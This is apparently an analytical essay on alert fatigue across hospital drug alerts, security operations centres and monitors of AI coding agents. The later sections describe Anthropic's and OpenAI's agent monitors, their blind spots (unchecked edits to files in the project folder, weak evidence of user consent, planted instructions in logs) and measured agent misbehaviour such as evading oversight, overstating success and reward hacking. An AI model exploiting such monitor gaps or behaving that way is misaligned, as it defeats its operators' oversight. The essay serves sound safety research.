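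Overall, Wong and colleagues found harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. These figures are simple averages of the five rows in the table, so rare overrides count as much as common ones. The gap between the two rates within each row is better evidence, but it still doesn't show how much harm obeying the alerts would have prevented, because experts are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient was already at high risk. Two older studies in the 2006 review measured preventable harm, which followed 0.8 percent of overrides in one study and none in the other.

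The experts in these studies agreed with one another unusually well. Poly and colleagues report kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.97, while Turan's simulated reviewers scored 0.52. The medical experts had detailed criteria for each type of alert, which probably explains much of the difference. Operators who want consistent judgements on flags could write similar criteria, though reviewers can agree on a mistaken rule.

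### Too much work or too many repeats?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One was overload, in which busy clinicians with complicated patients can't separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other was desensitisation, in which alerts lose their effect as clinicians get used to them.

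The study used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The software showed these clinicians 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders about care such as vaccines and screening tests. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts had almost no room to fall, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

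The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference to acceptance. But acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

The first of these results may reflect a limit on how much a clinician can do in one visit. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them accepts 0.6 per visit. If adding a fourth reminder lowers acceptance to 14 percent, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit, which is nearly the same number. Accepting the added reminder would then mostly mean passing over one of the others.

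The test gave little support to the desensitisation hypothesis. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and the response to only one peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccinations, and patients who came late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. But the test was small, and the clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had become numb to reminders in general, the response to a new one might have started low and had little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

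In these data, low acceptance is therefore linked more closely to repetition and the number of alerts per visit than to total workload or a new alert gradually losing its effect. It is less certain that repetition causes low acceptance. If ignored reminders come back at the next visit, clinicians who accept few reminders will see more repeats, so low acceptance would be causing the repetition. An experiment that hid repeats from some clinicians could settle this.

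Ignoring repeats can also be sensible, because a second alert contains no new information if nothing about the patient has changed. When clinicians overrode the first drug alert in a series, they overrode 99.9 percent of the repeats. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that staff didn't rely on the alerts because they weren't effective, and so felt no fatigue from them. A survey of fatigue would miss someone who had stopped relying on the alerts.

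### A 39-fold overdose

The physician Robert Wachter centred a book about computers in medicine on an overdose that happened in 2013 at his own institution, the University of California, San Francisco. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), the patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease who had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one pill of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening.

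A pharmacist had asked the doctor to correct the original order to 160 milligrams. According to Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine’s computer age*, the software kept the last unit the doctor had used, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. She typed 160, meaning the total dose, and the software multiplied it by the boy's weight, which produced an order for 38½ pills.

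The software warned the doctor that this was an overdose, and she dismissed the alert. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from PSNet, a US government-funded patient safety site. The software then warned a pharmacist, who also dismissed the alert. Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, says the institution's doctors received 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. The software didn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, according to Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*.

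A robot, rather than a pharmacist, then prepared the pills in bar-coded packets. The nurse was filling in on an unfamiliar ward and had doubts about the dose, but the computer confirmed it. The boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He swallowed them all, became anxious and confused, felt numbness and tingling, and later had a seizure, but he recovered.

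The colleagues' advice is stronger evidence of alert fatigue than the dismissals alone, because it shows that ignoring alerts had become a habit people passed on. A new doctor could learn it before seeing many false alerts. Reviewers of AI agents could pick up the same habit from one another, even if the operator gave each newcomer a light workload.

But fewer false alerts would have helped with only part of the problem. In Meyer's terms, the doctor and pharmacist complied too little with the computer's warnings, and the nurse relied too much on its confirmation. The confirmation showed that the pills matched the order, not that the order made sense. Changing how the software handled units would have prevented the error without anyone having to notice an alert.

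### Removing alerts

Wachter proposes removing any alert that people dismiss every time. That would work well for the trivial kidney alerts in intensive care. In Nanji's outpatient study, however, clinicians overrode 78 percent of kidney alerts, and only 12 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Clinicians can override an alert often even when it is usually right, so someone has to check the overrides before removing the alert.

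Deciding which alerts to remove is slow work, and experts may not approve many removals. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether they could safely switch off 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts throughout a hospital, and found limited opportunities to do so. Labelling alerts by seriousness left doctors better informed, but they overrode more alerts. In another study, which PSNet summarises, investigators reviewed antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. They found that many overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms, and they used their findings to remove some useless alerts.

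A lower override rate after such a clean-up may not mean people are paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose the hospital had removed half of all alerts, all of which pharmacists had been overriding. Of every 100 original alerts, 50 would remain, and pharmacists would override 43 of them, or 86 percent, without reading any alert more carefully. The clean-up would still have saved them time. To find out whether attention improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the clean-up.

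Another obstacle, according to PSNet, is that software developers fear lawsuits if a patient is harmed after they remove an alert. The makers of bedside monitors have a similar reason to keep them sensitive.

Some researchers have tried to automate the choice. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes machine-learning systems that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and use this to decide which ones to suppress. The evidence that this is feasible comes from single sites. A system that treats every override as proof of a bad alert would learn to hide the outpatient kidney alerts, most of which clinicians were wrong to dismiss. An AI monitor trained on the flags its reviewers reject would have the same weakness. Expert judgements on a sample of overrides would make better training data.

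### Making alerts impossible to override

A hospital can instead refuse to let doctors override certain alerts. Poly and colleagues recommend such hard stops for drug interaction, kidney and older-patient alerts that might prevent harm. Their own figures are a reason for caution, because experts in the 2016–2017 intensive care study approved 87.5 percent of overrides of kidney alerts. A hard stop on all of those alerts would mostly have blocked reasonable orders.

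The 2006 review describes a hospital where doctors could never override a penicillin allergy alert. It also notes that allergy records are often incomplete or only partly correct. A patient with a mistaken entry could therefore miss the best drug, and the doctor could not correct the error while prescribing. Cancelling an order because of an alert can itself be a medication error.

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic in Septra. In 57 percent of cases, doctors who met the block did not reorder the drug, compared with 14 percent in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. The block clearly succeeded by the usual measure, alert acceptance, and the researchers found the delays only because they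 were also tracking what happened to the patients.

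## Security alerts and the analysts who sort them

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Sensors compare activity with rules, such as "flag any machine that tries to reach 250 others within five seconds". A central system collects the matches, combines related ones and puts the results in a queue. Junior analysts review the queue first, usually following a written procedure called a playbook. They close most alerts and pass a few on to senior colleagues, who investigate and decide whether to cut off a machine or an account.

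Sorting security alerts is closer to agent monitoring than responding to hospital alarms is. Analysts look for rare misconduct among mostly ordinary activity, so Axelsson's base-rate argument applies. They also work mostly from logs, as people reviewing an agent do, whereas a nurse can look at the patient.

### What analysts count as false

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of them British. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and 2 disagreed. Estimates of how often an alert was real varied widely. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

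The same respondents were evenly split on whether intrusion detectors are inadequate, which is odd if most alarms are mistakes. The interviews suggest this is because most of the "false" alarms are benign triggers. One incident responder said the probability of a benign trigger is usually very high. That is the judgement of a few experienced people rather than a count, and Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, so other centres may differ.

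Many benign triggers come from poor communication. One centre investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and found that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the analysts. The networking team, who sat next to them, didn't know either. Another analyst spent time on a large flow of data between a customer and another company before learning that the customer had just bought the second company. A message to the analysts, rather than a better detector, would have prevented both investigations.

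Analysts distrusted some alarms more than others. They respected the rules they had written for their own network, especially rules that combined several sources of evidence. They had little respect for commercial detectors that gave a one-sentence description and kept their logic secret.

Incentives also affect what analysts do with a doubtful alarm. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. Analysts at firms that monitor networks for paying customers may instead pass on too many alarms. One engineer said most were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer. Analysts at the first kind of centre might clear a wrongly flagged agent without investigating, while those at the second might report it to its operator with little more investigation.

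### Alerts at a supercomputing centre

Yang and colleagues supplied the count that the interviews lacked. They studied a nine-person security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose network has more than 17,000 active users. Of the 115 million alerts they collected from 2018 to 2022, they sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 onwards by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
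|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The figures for failed attacks and benign triggers are minimums, because the researchers counted only clear cases. Even with help from two of the centre's analysts, they left almost a quarter of the alerts unexplained.

Three causes account for about 94 percent of the benign triggers. Security firms the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million. Another 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed, which are closer to a hospital's nonactionable alarms. A third group of 1.4 million came mainly from partner organisations' websites hosted on the centre's own machines. A few fixes could remove much of the analysts' workload, as with the San Francisco heart alarms.

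The 0.01 percent figure can be misleading because all 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. The centre had one successful attack about every six months, so an analyst there could do the job well for months without seeing one.

Automatic blocking handled some alerts but left about 13,764 a day for people. Even if all nine team members had spent eight hours every day on this work alone, they would have had 19 seconds per alert, so they can't have read each one carefully.

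Even so, the centre's monitoring tool helped it find one of the three attacks, in which somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's computers. The attack produced a single alert on a day with 24,921. The centre had written a rule for this kind of mining after an earlier case raised no alert. An alert from a specific rule that rarely matches anything can evidently stand out even in a very long queue.

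The attack with 1,101 alerts took longer to notice. The intruder got in through a database account with no password. The first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Fatigue and the early hour may both have contributed to the delay. The centre has fewer people working at night, and it discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

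### How reasonable exceptions leave gaps

A centre with too many alerts has to cut them down. Analysts start to close familiar alerts on sight, and the team mutes noisy rules, excludes trusted machines and raises thresholds. Each of these measures can be sensible.

Suppose an analyst has seen the same warning about outdated Java a hundred times, always on machines that the company has decided not to update. The analyst is probably right to close the next one on sight. But if an attacker exploits one of those machines, the warning about it will look the same as the others.

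Muting a rule goes further because it hides the alert from everyone, as turning down a bedside alarm does. The rule behind most of the 1.4 million alerts about partner websites is meant to catch machines that an intruder has taken over. Switching it off would have removed nearly 10 percent of all alerts in the period, but also a warning sign of those intrusions.

Excluding the hired testers' addresses would have removed another 19 percent, but it would also have hidden anyone who broke into a tester's computer and attacked from there. A narrower exception is safer. The Illinois centre exempts certain machines from certain alerts, for example because their job is to move large amounts of data, and it can still see anything else those machines do.

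Higher thresholds remove weak signals, most of which are not followed by an attack. In the month before the database attack, the same intruder scanned the network on five separate days, which raised five alerts. These were the only early warning, but nobody could reasonably have picked them out from more than three million alerts about scanning, so a threshold that removed them would have seemed harmless.

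Merging alerts can also destroy evidence. The Illinois monitoring tool combines many scans by one attacker into a single alert and drops the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52 percent of the alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years. If an agent's log were shortened like this, a reviewer might later be unable to tell whether a flag was right.

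The gaps also add up. Suppose four people each make one change, and each change hides 5 percent of the attacks that the others leave visible. Together they hide 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19 percent, though each person accepted only a small loss and nobody approved the total. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the real figure would be hard to measure because a muted rule leaves no record of what it would have caught.

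There is also no evidence that such changes caused the misses in Illinois. Four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant alert. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of network monitoring, which can't easily detect a stolen password or a small theft of data. Exceptions could plausibly add up to a gap in detection, but a study still needs to count the attacks missed because of each one.

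Poor records can also cause the opposite problem. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data, active on 573 of 578 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking. Recording who made each exception, why, and when it expires would prompt the team to close old gaps and help colleagues recognize harmless activity.

### The Target breach

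The usual example of alert fatigue in security is the 2013 theft of about 40 million customers' card details from Target, an American retailer. There is much better public evidence that the alarm worked than there is for the standard explanation that analysts ignored it because false alarms had worn them down.

Intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013 with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put software on the tills to copy card details, and on 30 November they installed more software to send the data out. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based largely on press accounts, says that a FireEye detector raised urgent alerts on 30 November and again around 2 December. Target's antivirus software also detected suspicious behaviour on the same server at about the time of the first alert. The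 intruders began sending data out on 2 December, and Target started investigating only after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

Target's analysts in Bangalore passed the FireEye alert on to the security team in Minneapolis. The team didn't react "for some reason", according to a Bloomberg Businessweek account quoted in MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). The account drew on interviews with more than ten former Target employees.

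Finkle and Heavey's *Target declined to act on early alert of cyber breach* quotes a Target spokeswoman who said that the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* gives a longer version of the statement, which also mentions the vast number of technical events that the company logs each week. This might suggest that the alert was lost among them.

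Target's own figures make it less likely that alerts overwhelmed its security team. In *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, the company's finance chief, Mulligan (2014), testified that its systems logged more than a billion activities a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred events for the team. The team opened dozens of cases a day. If each event took five minutes to check, 300 of them would occupy three or four people, which a large company can afford.

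The team could still have learned to distrust the alerts. If nearly all of a few hundred daily events were harmless, even a well-rested analyst would expect the next one to be harmless too. The FireEye alert also had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave analysts little reason to treat it differently. The Senate Commerce Committee report says staff may have taken it for a false positive, but only "if the system was frequently alarming". No public count exists of how many FireEye alerts Target received or how many were false, and the person who made the decision has not given a public account. The analysts in Bangalore did pass the alert on, which also counts against the idea that staff had stopped responding to alerts in general.

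Before the attack, Target's security team had turned off the FireEye feature that automatically deleted malicious software, and wrongful flags may have mattered more by prompting that decision. The blogger Dissent (2014), in *Target ignored its own warning system*, quotes a Reuters report in which two outside experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the feature was known for wrongly flagging harmless data, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. The experts were describing customers in general, so their explanation may not apply to Target. But it fits Alahmadi and colleagues' finding that most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms could disrupt the business. With the feature off, stopping the theft depended on a person acting on the alert.

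According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-531*, Mulligan accepted that the contractor's poor security was also a factor. He said Target had properly separated the parts of its network, but he couldn't explain how the intruders had moved from the outer part to the tills. Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) treats the case as a failure of incident response. That is a safer explanation than fatigue because it fits the known facts without assuming anything about the analysts' state of mind.

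Target and its executives had reason to present the decision as a considered judgement, because the company was facing lawsuits. Former employees may have had their own reasons to criticise it. But in both accounts, the alert reached people who could have acted on it, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

### Letting software sort the alerts

In 2020 the Illinois centre began to block some suspicious addresses automatically. Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from one period, and the system had handled 44.9 percent of them. It was meant to act only on patterns that almost certainly indicated an attack, yet about 39 percent of the alerts it handled were benign triggers.

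Many of the benign triggers came from hired testers and other known scanners, for whom a block may be a minor nuisance, so that error rate may be less alarming than it sounds. Blocking a researcher in the middle of an experiment would do much more harm. Yang and colleagues counted alerts rather than people, so their figures don't show how often this happened. The figures also can't show how much work the system saved overall. Daily alerts fell from about 135,000 before the change to 25,000 afterwards, but the centre had also improved its rules, and a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) had inflated the earlier figure.

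Anyone who wants to replace analysts with software also needs to know how well the analysts do. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right 83 percent of the time but could seldom justify their answers correctly.

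As with the overridden kidney alerts, a high score is easy to get when most alarms are false. The lack of good reasons is a separate problem, because a colleague can't check a decision without a reason, and neither can an operator who wants to know why a reviewer upheld a flag. A poor explanation doesn't mean the decision was a guess, since experts often recognise patterns they can't put into words.

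Developers increasingly propose language models for this work. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, warn that attackers can plant instructions in the logs such a model reads, and they advise keeping a person involved when the model proposes a response. Withholding such text from the model, as Anthropic does with its monitor, would remove most of the evidence the model needs to sort alerts.

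### Intruders and agents

Security centres mostly deal with outsiders whose activity nobody wants. If the Illinois centre blocks an unknown address that has been guessing passwords, it loses nothing when the block is right and usually little when it is wrong. An operator who stops an agent always loses some work, and if the flag was wrong, the work was useful. Automatic blocking rules that suit a network's outer edge would therefore be too strict for most agents.

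The FireEye setting is a better comparison because it acted on the company's own email and web traffic. Customers reportedly turned the setting off once false alarms began to interrupt work they needed. Operators might do the same with a monitor that keeps stopping a useful agent, and they would then lose the monitor's protection against real violations.

A failed attempt also matters more when it comes from an agent than from an outside attacker. A centre that faces millions of failed attacks can ignore most of them, since three quarters of the attacking addresses in Illinois were active for only one day. An agent whose attempt fails will still be running the next day, with the same tendencies and perhaps wider permissions, so its operator should investigate the attempt.

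Investigating a flagged agent is easier in some ways than investigating a security alert. The operator knows what task the agent was given, can usually read every command, and can run the task again to see whether the behaviour recurs. A security analyst often can't find out who was using an address. The analysts could have quickly resolved many of the benign triggers that puzzled them if the log had included the instruction that led to the action.

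Agents most resemble intruders who use a valid account, because both act with permissions that somebody granted. Seven of the 11 successful attacks in Illinois involved stolen accounts, including all four that raised no relevant alert. The account's owner or another user noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the rest. Rules designed to spot outsiders may also work poorly on an agent, because its permissions can allow both harmful and harmless actions. A monitor then has to judge whether an action fits the task, which is harder than matching a pattern and leaves more room for wrongful flags.

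## Monitors of AI agents in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, leaving them to judge whether the action fitted the task. The user had usually set the task, so they knew what they wanted, unlike a security analyst looking at a stranger's traffic. But they might have to answer hundreds of these prompts in a day.

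### How users answer approval prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of the prompts. By August, it put the share at 97 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of plans, in which Claude Code sets out how it will do a whole task.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A narrow rule might allow only a program that formats code. But many users had allowed every Python script, which permits almost everything, because a Python script can delete files or run any other command. Prompts were switched off from the start in 25 percent of interactive sessions.

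A careful reviewer of a well-behaved agent would approve nearly every prompt, and so would a user who clicks through without reading. Anthropic takes the approval rate of about 97 percent as a sign that many users don't read the prompts, which may well be true. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. Someone who refused only those would approve 99.9 percent, more than real users do. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so at least 29 of those refusals would be of harmless commands, perhaps because the user preferred another way of doing the job.

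The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret. A plan contains many choices a programmer may have opinions about, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes, while a request to run the project's tests offers little to object to. Still, the 39 percent suggests that users read some of what Claude Code shows them and haven't become numb to all its requests.

Between March and August, refusals fell from 7 to 3 per 100 prompts. Users may have grown tired of the prompts, or the agent may have improved and proposed fewer bad commands. The group of users answering prompts had probably changed too, since anyone who switches prompts off no longer counts towards the approval rate. If the most impatient users switched them off, those who remained should have refused more often. Rules that allow routine commands should also have raised the refusal rate, because they remove prompts that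 users always approve, so the cause of the fall must have outweighed both effects.

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of careless approval, because every tester should have refused the planted commands. Switching prompts off doesn't prove carelessness either, because a user who runs the agent on a throwaway copy of a project, without passwords or network access, has little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts were this low-risk.

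### A fast filter and a second look

Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic developed to replace most prompts, screens actions according to the damage they could do. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run unchecked, as do commands covered by a user's narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can undo a change. Everything else, including shell commands such as `rm -rf`, goes to a language model that acts as the monitor. Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the monitor.

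Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's commands from the monitor. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something. A version that received everything did worse in Anthropic's tests. A version that received the commands without the user's messages missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

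The monitor first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs. If the answer is to block it, the monitor considers the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real violations, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real violations missed | Artificial leaks missed |
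|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage would have blocked, so it reduces wrongful blocks and increases missed violations. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, it releases about 810 of the 850 that the first stage stops. It also releases about 10 of every 100 violations.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common violations are. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, the second stage prevents about 7,800 wrongful blocks for every additional violation it lets through. If one action in 100 is a violation, it prevents about 77. In Turan's example, a missed violation was 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review. If a missed violation were also 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, the second stage would be worth having in both cases.

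The 17 percent miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4 percent. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out violations that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later. The monitor may be worse at catching the unnoticed violations.

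In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Requiring clearer evidence of agreement would probably cause more wrongful blocks, since people rarely spell out every step they want.

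Anthropic has changed the monitor since it measured these rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor for two weeks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic's August account of this work doesn't include a new false-positive rate. That rate could have risen, because a stricter monitor blocks more harmless actions, or fallen, because better information helps the monitor recognize them. For example, the monitor now has information on whether a project has unsaved changes before it judges a command that would discard them, and the command is harmless if there are none.

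### Wrongful blocks over a long session

A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction not to try to get round it. After a wrongful block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in a person. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the run instead, so repeated wrongful blocks can waste a night's work.

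With a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 200 harmless checked actions has 0.8 wrongful blocks on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>, or about 55 percent.

But the errors are not independent, because all the actions in a session follow from the same instructions and take place in the same project. If the user's request was vague, the monitor may wrongly flag every step that follows from it. The monitor can also repeat a mistake when the agent retries a blocked command in a slightly different form.

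Suppose that after each wrongful block, the monitor has a 50 percent chance of wrongly blocking the next action, while the average stays at 0.8 wrongful blocks per session. The wrongful blocks then come in runs of two on average, with 0.4 runs per session. Only about 33 percent of sessions would contain a wrongful block, but about 10 percent would contain three in a row and need a person, compared with about one in 80,000 if the errors were independent. When errors cluster, fewer sessions have a wrongful block, but those that do are much more likely to stop.

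*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May had contained a block of any kind. If wrongful blocks occurred independently on 0.4 percent of checked actions, about 10 percent of sessions with 26 checked actions would contain at least one. Gusto's sessions may therefore contain few checked actions, or its wrongful blocks may cluster or be rarer than in Anthropic's own data.

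Vorwerck presents the 10 percent figure as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. Supporting that claim would require knowing how many of the blocks were correct. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, said that the blocks he had seen made sense, but his comment appeared in a company's promotional article about its own product.

The share of correct blocks depends on how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of oversight in around 2 percent and severe overstatement of success in around 2 percent, though some sessions may have contained both. If 2 percent of sessions contain one violation each, and a session has 200 checked actions, the base rate is 1 violation in 10,000 actions. At that rate, about 2 percent of the monitor's blocks would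 be correct, as in the earlier calculation. This estimate is rough because a bad session may contain several violations, and some of the behaviour in Zhang's sample, such as a false report of success, involves no command that auto mode could block.

### Worse results on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, where it did far worse. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where jobs with very similar names belong to other people. The prompts vary in how explicit they are, how many targets they seem to cover, and whether they concern a test system or a live one. A fixed rule determines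 which targets the user has authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the system.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something:

| | Unauthorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed after a check | 64 | 47 |
| Allowed without a check | 51 | 42 |

Auto mode missed 81 percent of the violations and blocked 20 percent of the authorised actions. Among the 160 actions that reached the monitor, it missed 70 percent of the violations and blocked 32 percent of the authorised actions.

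Of the 49 blocks, 27 were right, a precision of 55 percent. The estimate for ordinary work is 2 percent. Precision was higher in the test only because violations were so common, with 57 percent of the actions that reached the monitor being unauthorised. A block was therefore no evidence that the agent had done wrong, and blocking the same number of actions at random would have done about as well.

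The choice of tasks explains much of the difference from Anthropic's rates. In everyday coding, most actions are far from a violation, so the monitor can easily classify them as harmless. AmPermBench puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and the monitor lacks the information needed to distinguish them. An agent can list the jobs on the cluster and find the user's job, but the monitor never receives that list. The earlier example of job abc123 has the same problem.

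The 51 unchecked violations have a different cause. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, where auto mode doesn't check edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a chore, it often edited the record directly. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate evasion, because the agent was using the most natural tool it had. Many real systems would not respond to such an edit, but some projects keep the settings of live systems in ordinary files, and an edit to one of those could take effect before anyone undid it.

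The counting method also affected the rate of wrongful blocks. When the monitor blocked a command to restart several services, the agent retried them one at a time, and the researchers counted each further block as another error. Service restarts produced 13 of the 22 wrongful blocks and only 1 of the 27 correct ones. Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once, with one model, in April 2026. A language model judged every action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The 32 percent is therefore a poor guide to the rate in other work, but the result is good evidence that a monitor can have a low error rate on ordinary actions and still be unable to judge ambiguous ones.

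The monitor wrongly blocked 9 percent of authorised actions on test systems and 35 percent on live ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88 to 75 percent. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a risky action that may be authorised, instead of refusing it. Users would again have to answer some prompts, but in cases where they have information that the monitor lacks.

The agent completed 33 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 30 percent with no check, a difference of about four tasks in 128. The largest improvement was in service restarts, from 44 to 59 percent. Ji and colleagues credit the monitor with stopping unauthorised restarts, but they counted only one correct block for service restarts. Chance may explain some of the improvement. The agent may also have made fewer mistakes after the blocks led it to restart services one by one.

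### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. It reported earlier in 2026 that a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking checked about 99.9 percent of this activity. The monitor received everything the agent had read, written and done, including its reasoning, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. A monitor with this much information can check whether an agent looked up a job number or guessed it, so it should wrongly flag fewer benign actions. But it also receives the agent's excuses and any instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. Anthropic withholds both from its monitor.

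Across tens of millions of sessions, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them on tests by staff. Hired attackers similarly set off many of the alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre. The monitor may have described what happened in a test correctly, but the alert doesn't show how the agent behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it.

Even if all 1,000 alerts were wrong, fewer than about one session in 10,000 would have drawn a wrongful alert at this level, a rate reviewers can manage. The monitor's precision can't be calculated without knowing how many alerts investigators upheld. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had caught everything employees reported independently, which is evidence about missed violations rather than wrongful flags.

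OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers the system had by October. First, activation probes, which are small programs, look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. Then a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond. If each layer can dismiss flags from the one before, precision should rise with each layer, as it does in Anthropic's second stage, but so should the number of missed violations.

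OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal activity. The audits are a better source for estimating precision, the share of flags that are correct, because in a test the company decides how many violations to include. Neither Anthropic's error rates nor OpenAI's count of 1,000 alerts is enough to calculate precision in daily use.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for misconduct. The models caught about 98 percent of reward hacking, but they also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about 40 percent of their flags were correct. That figure depends on how much misconduct the logs contained, so it won't hold for agents that cheat less often. Forty percent isn't low by the standards of hospitals or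 security centres. Anyone who cares about the cheating would be willing to read five flags to find two real cases, but a large company might have to read thousands of flags.

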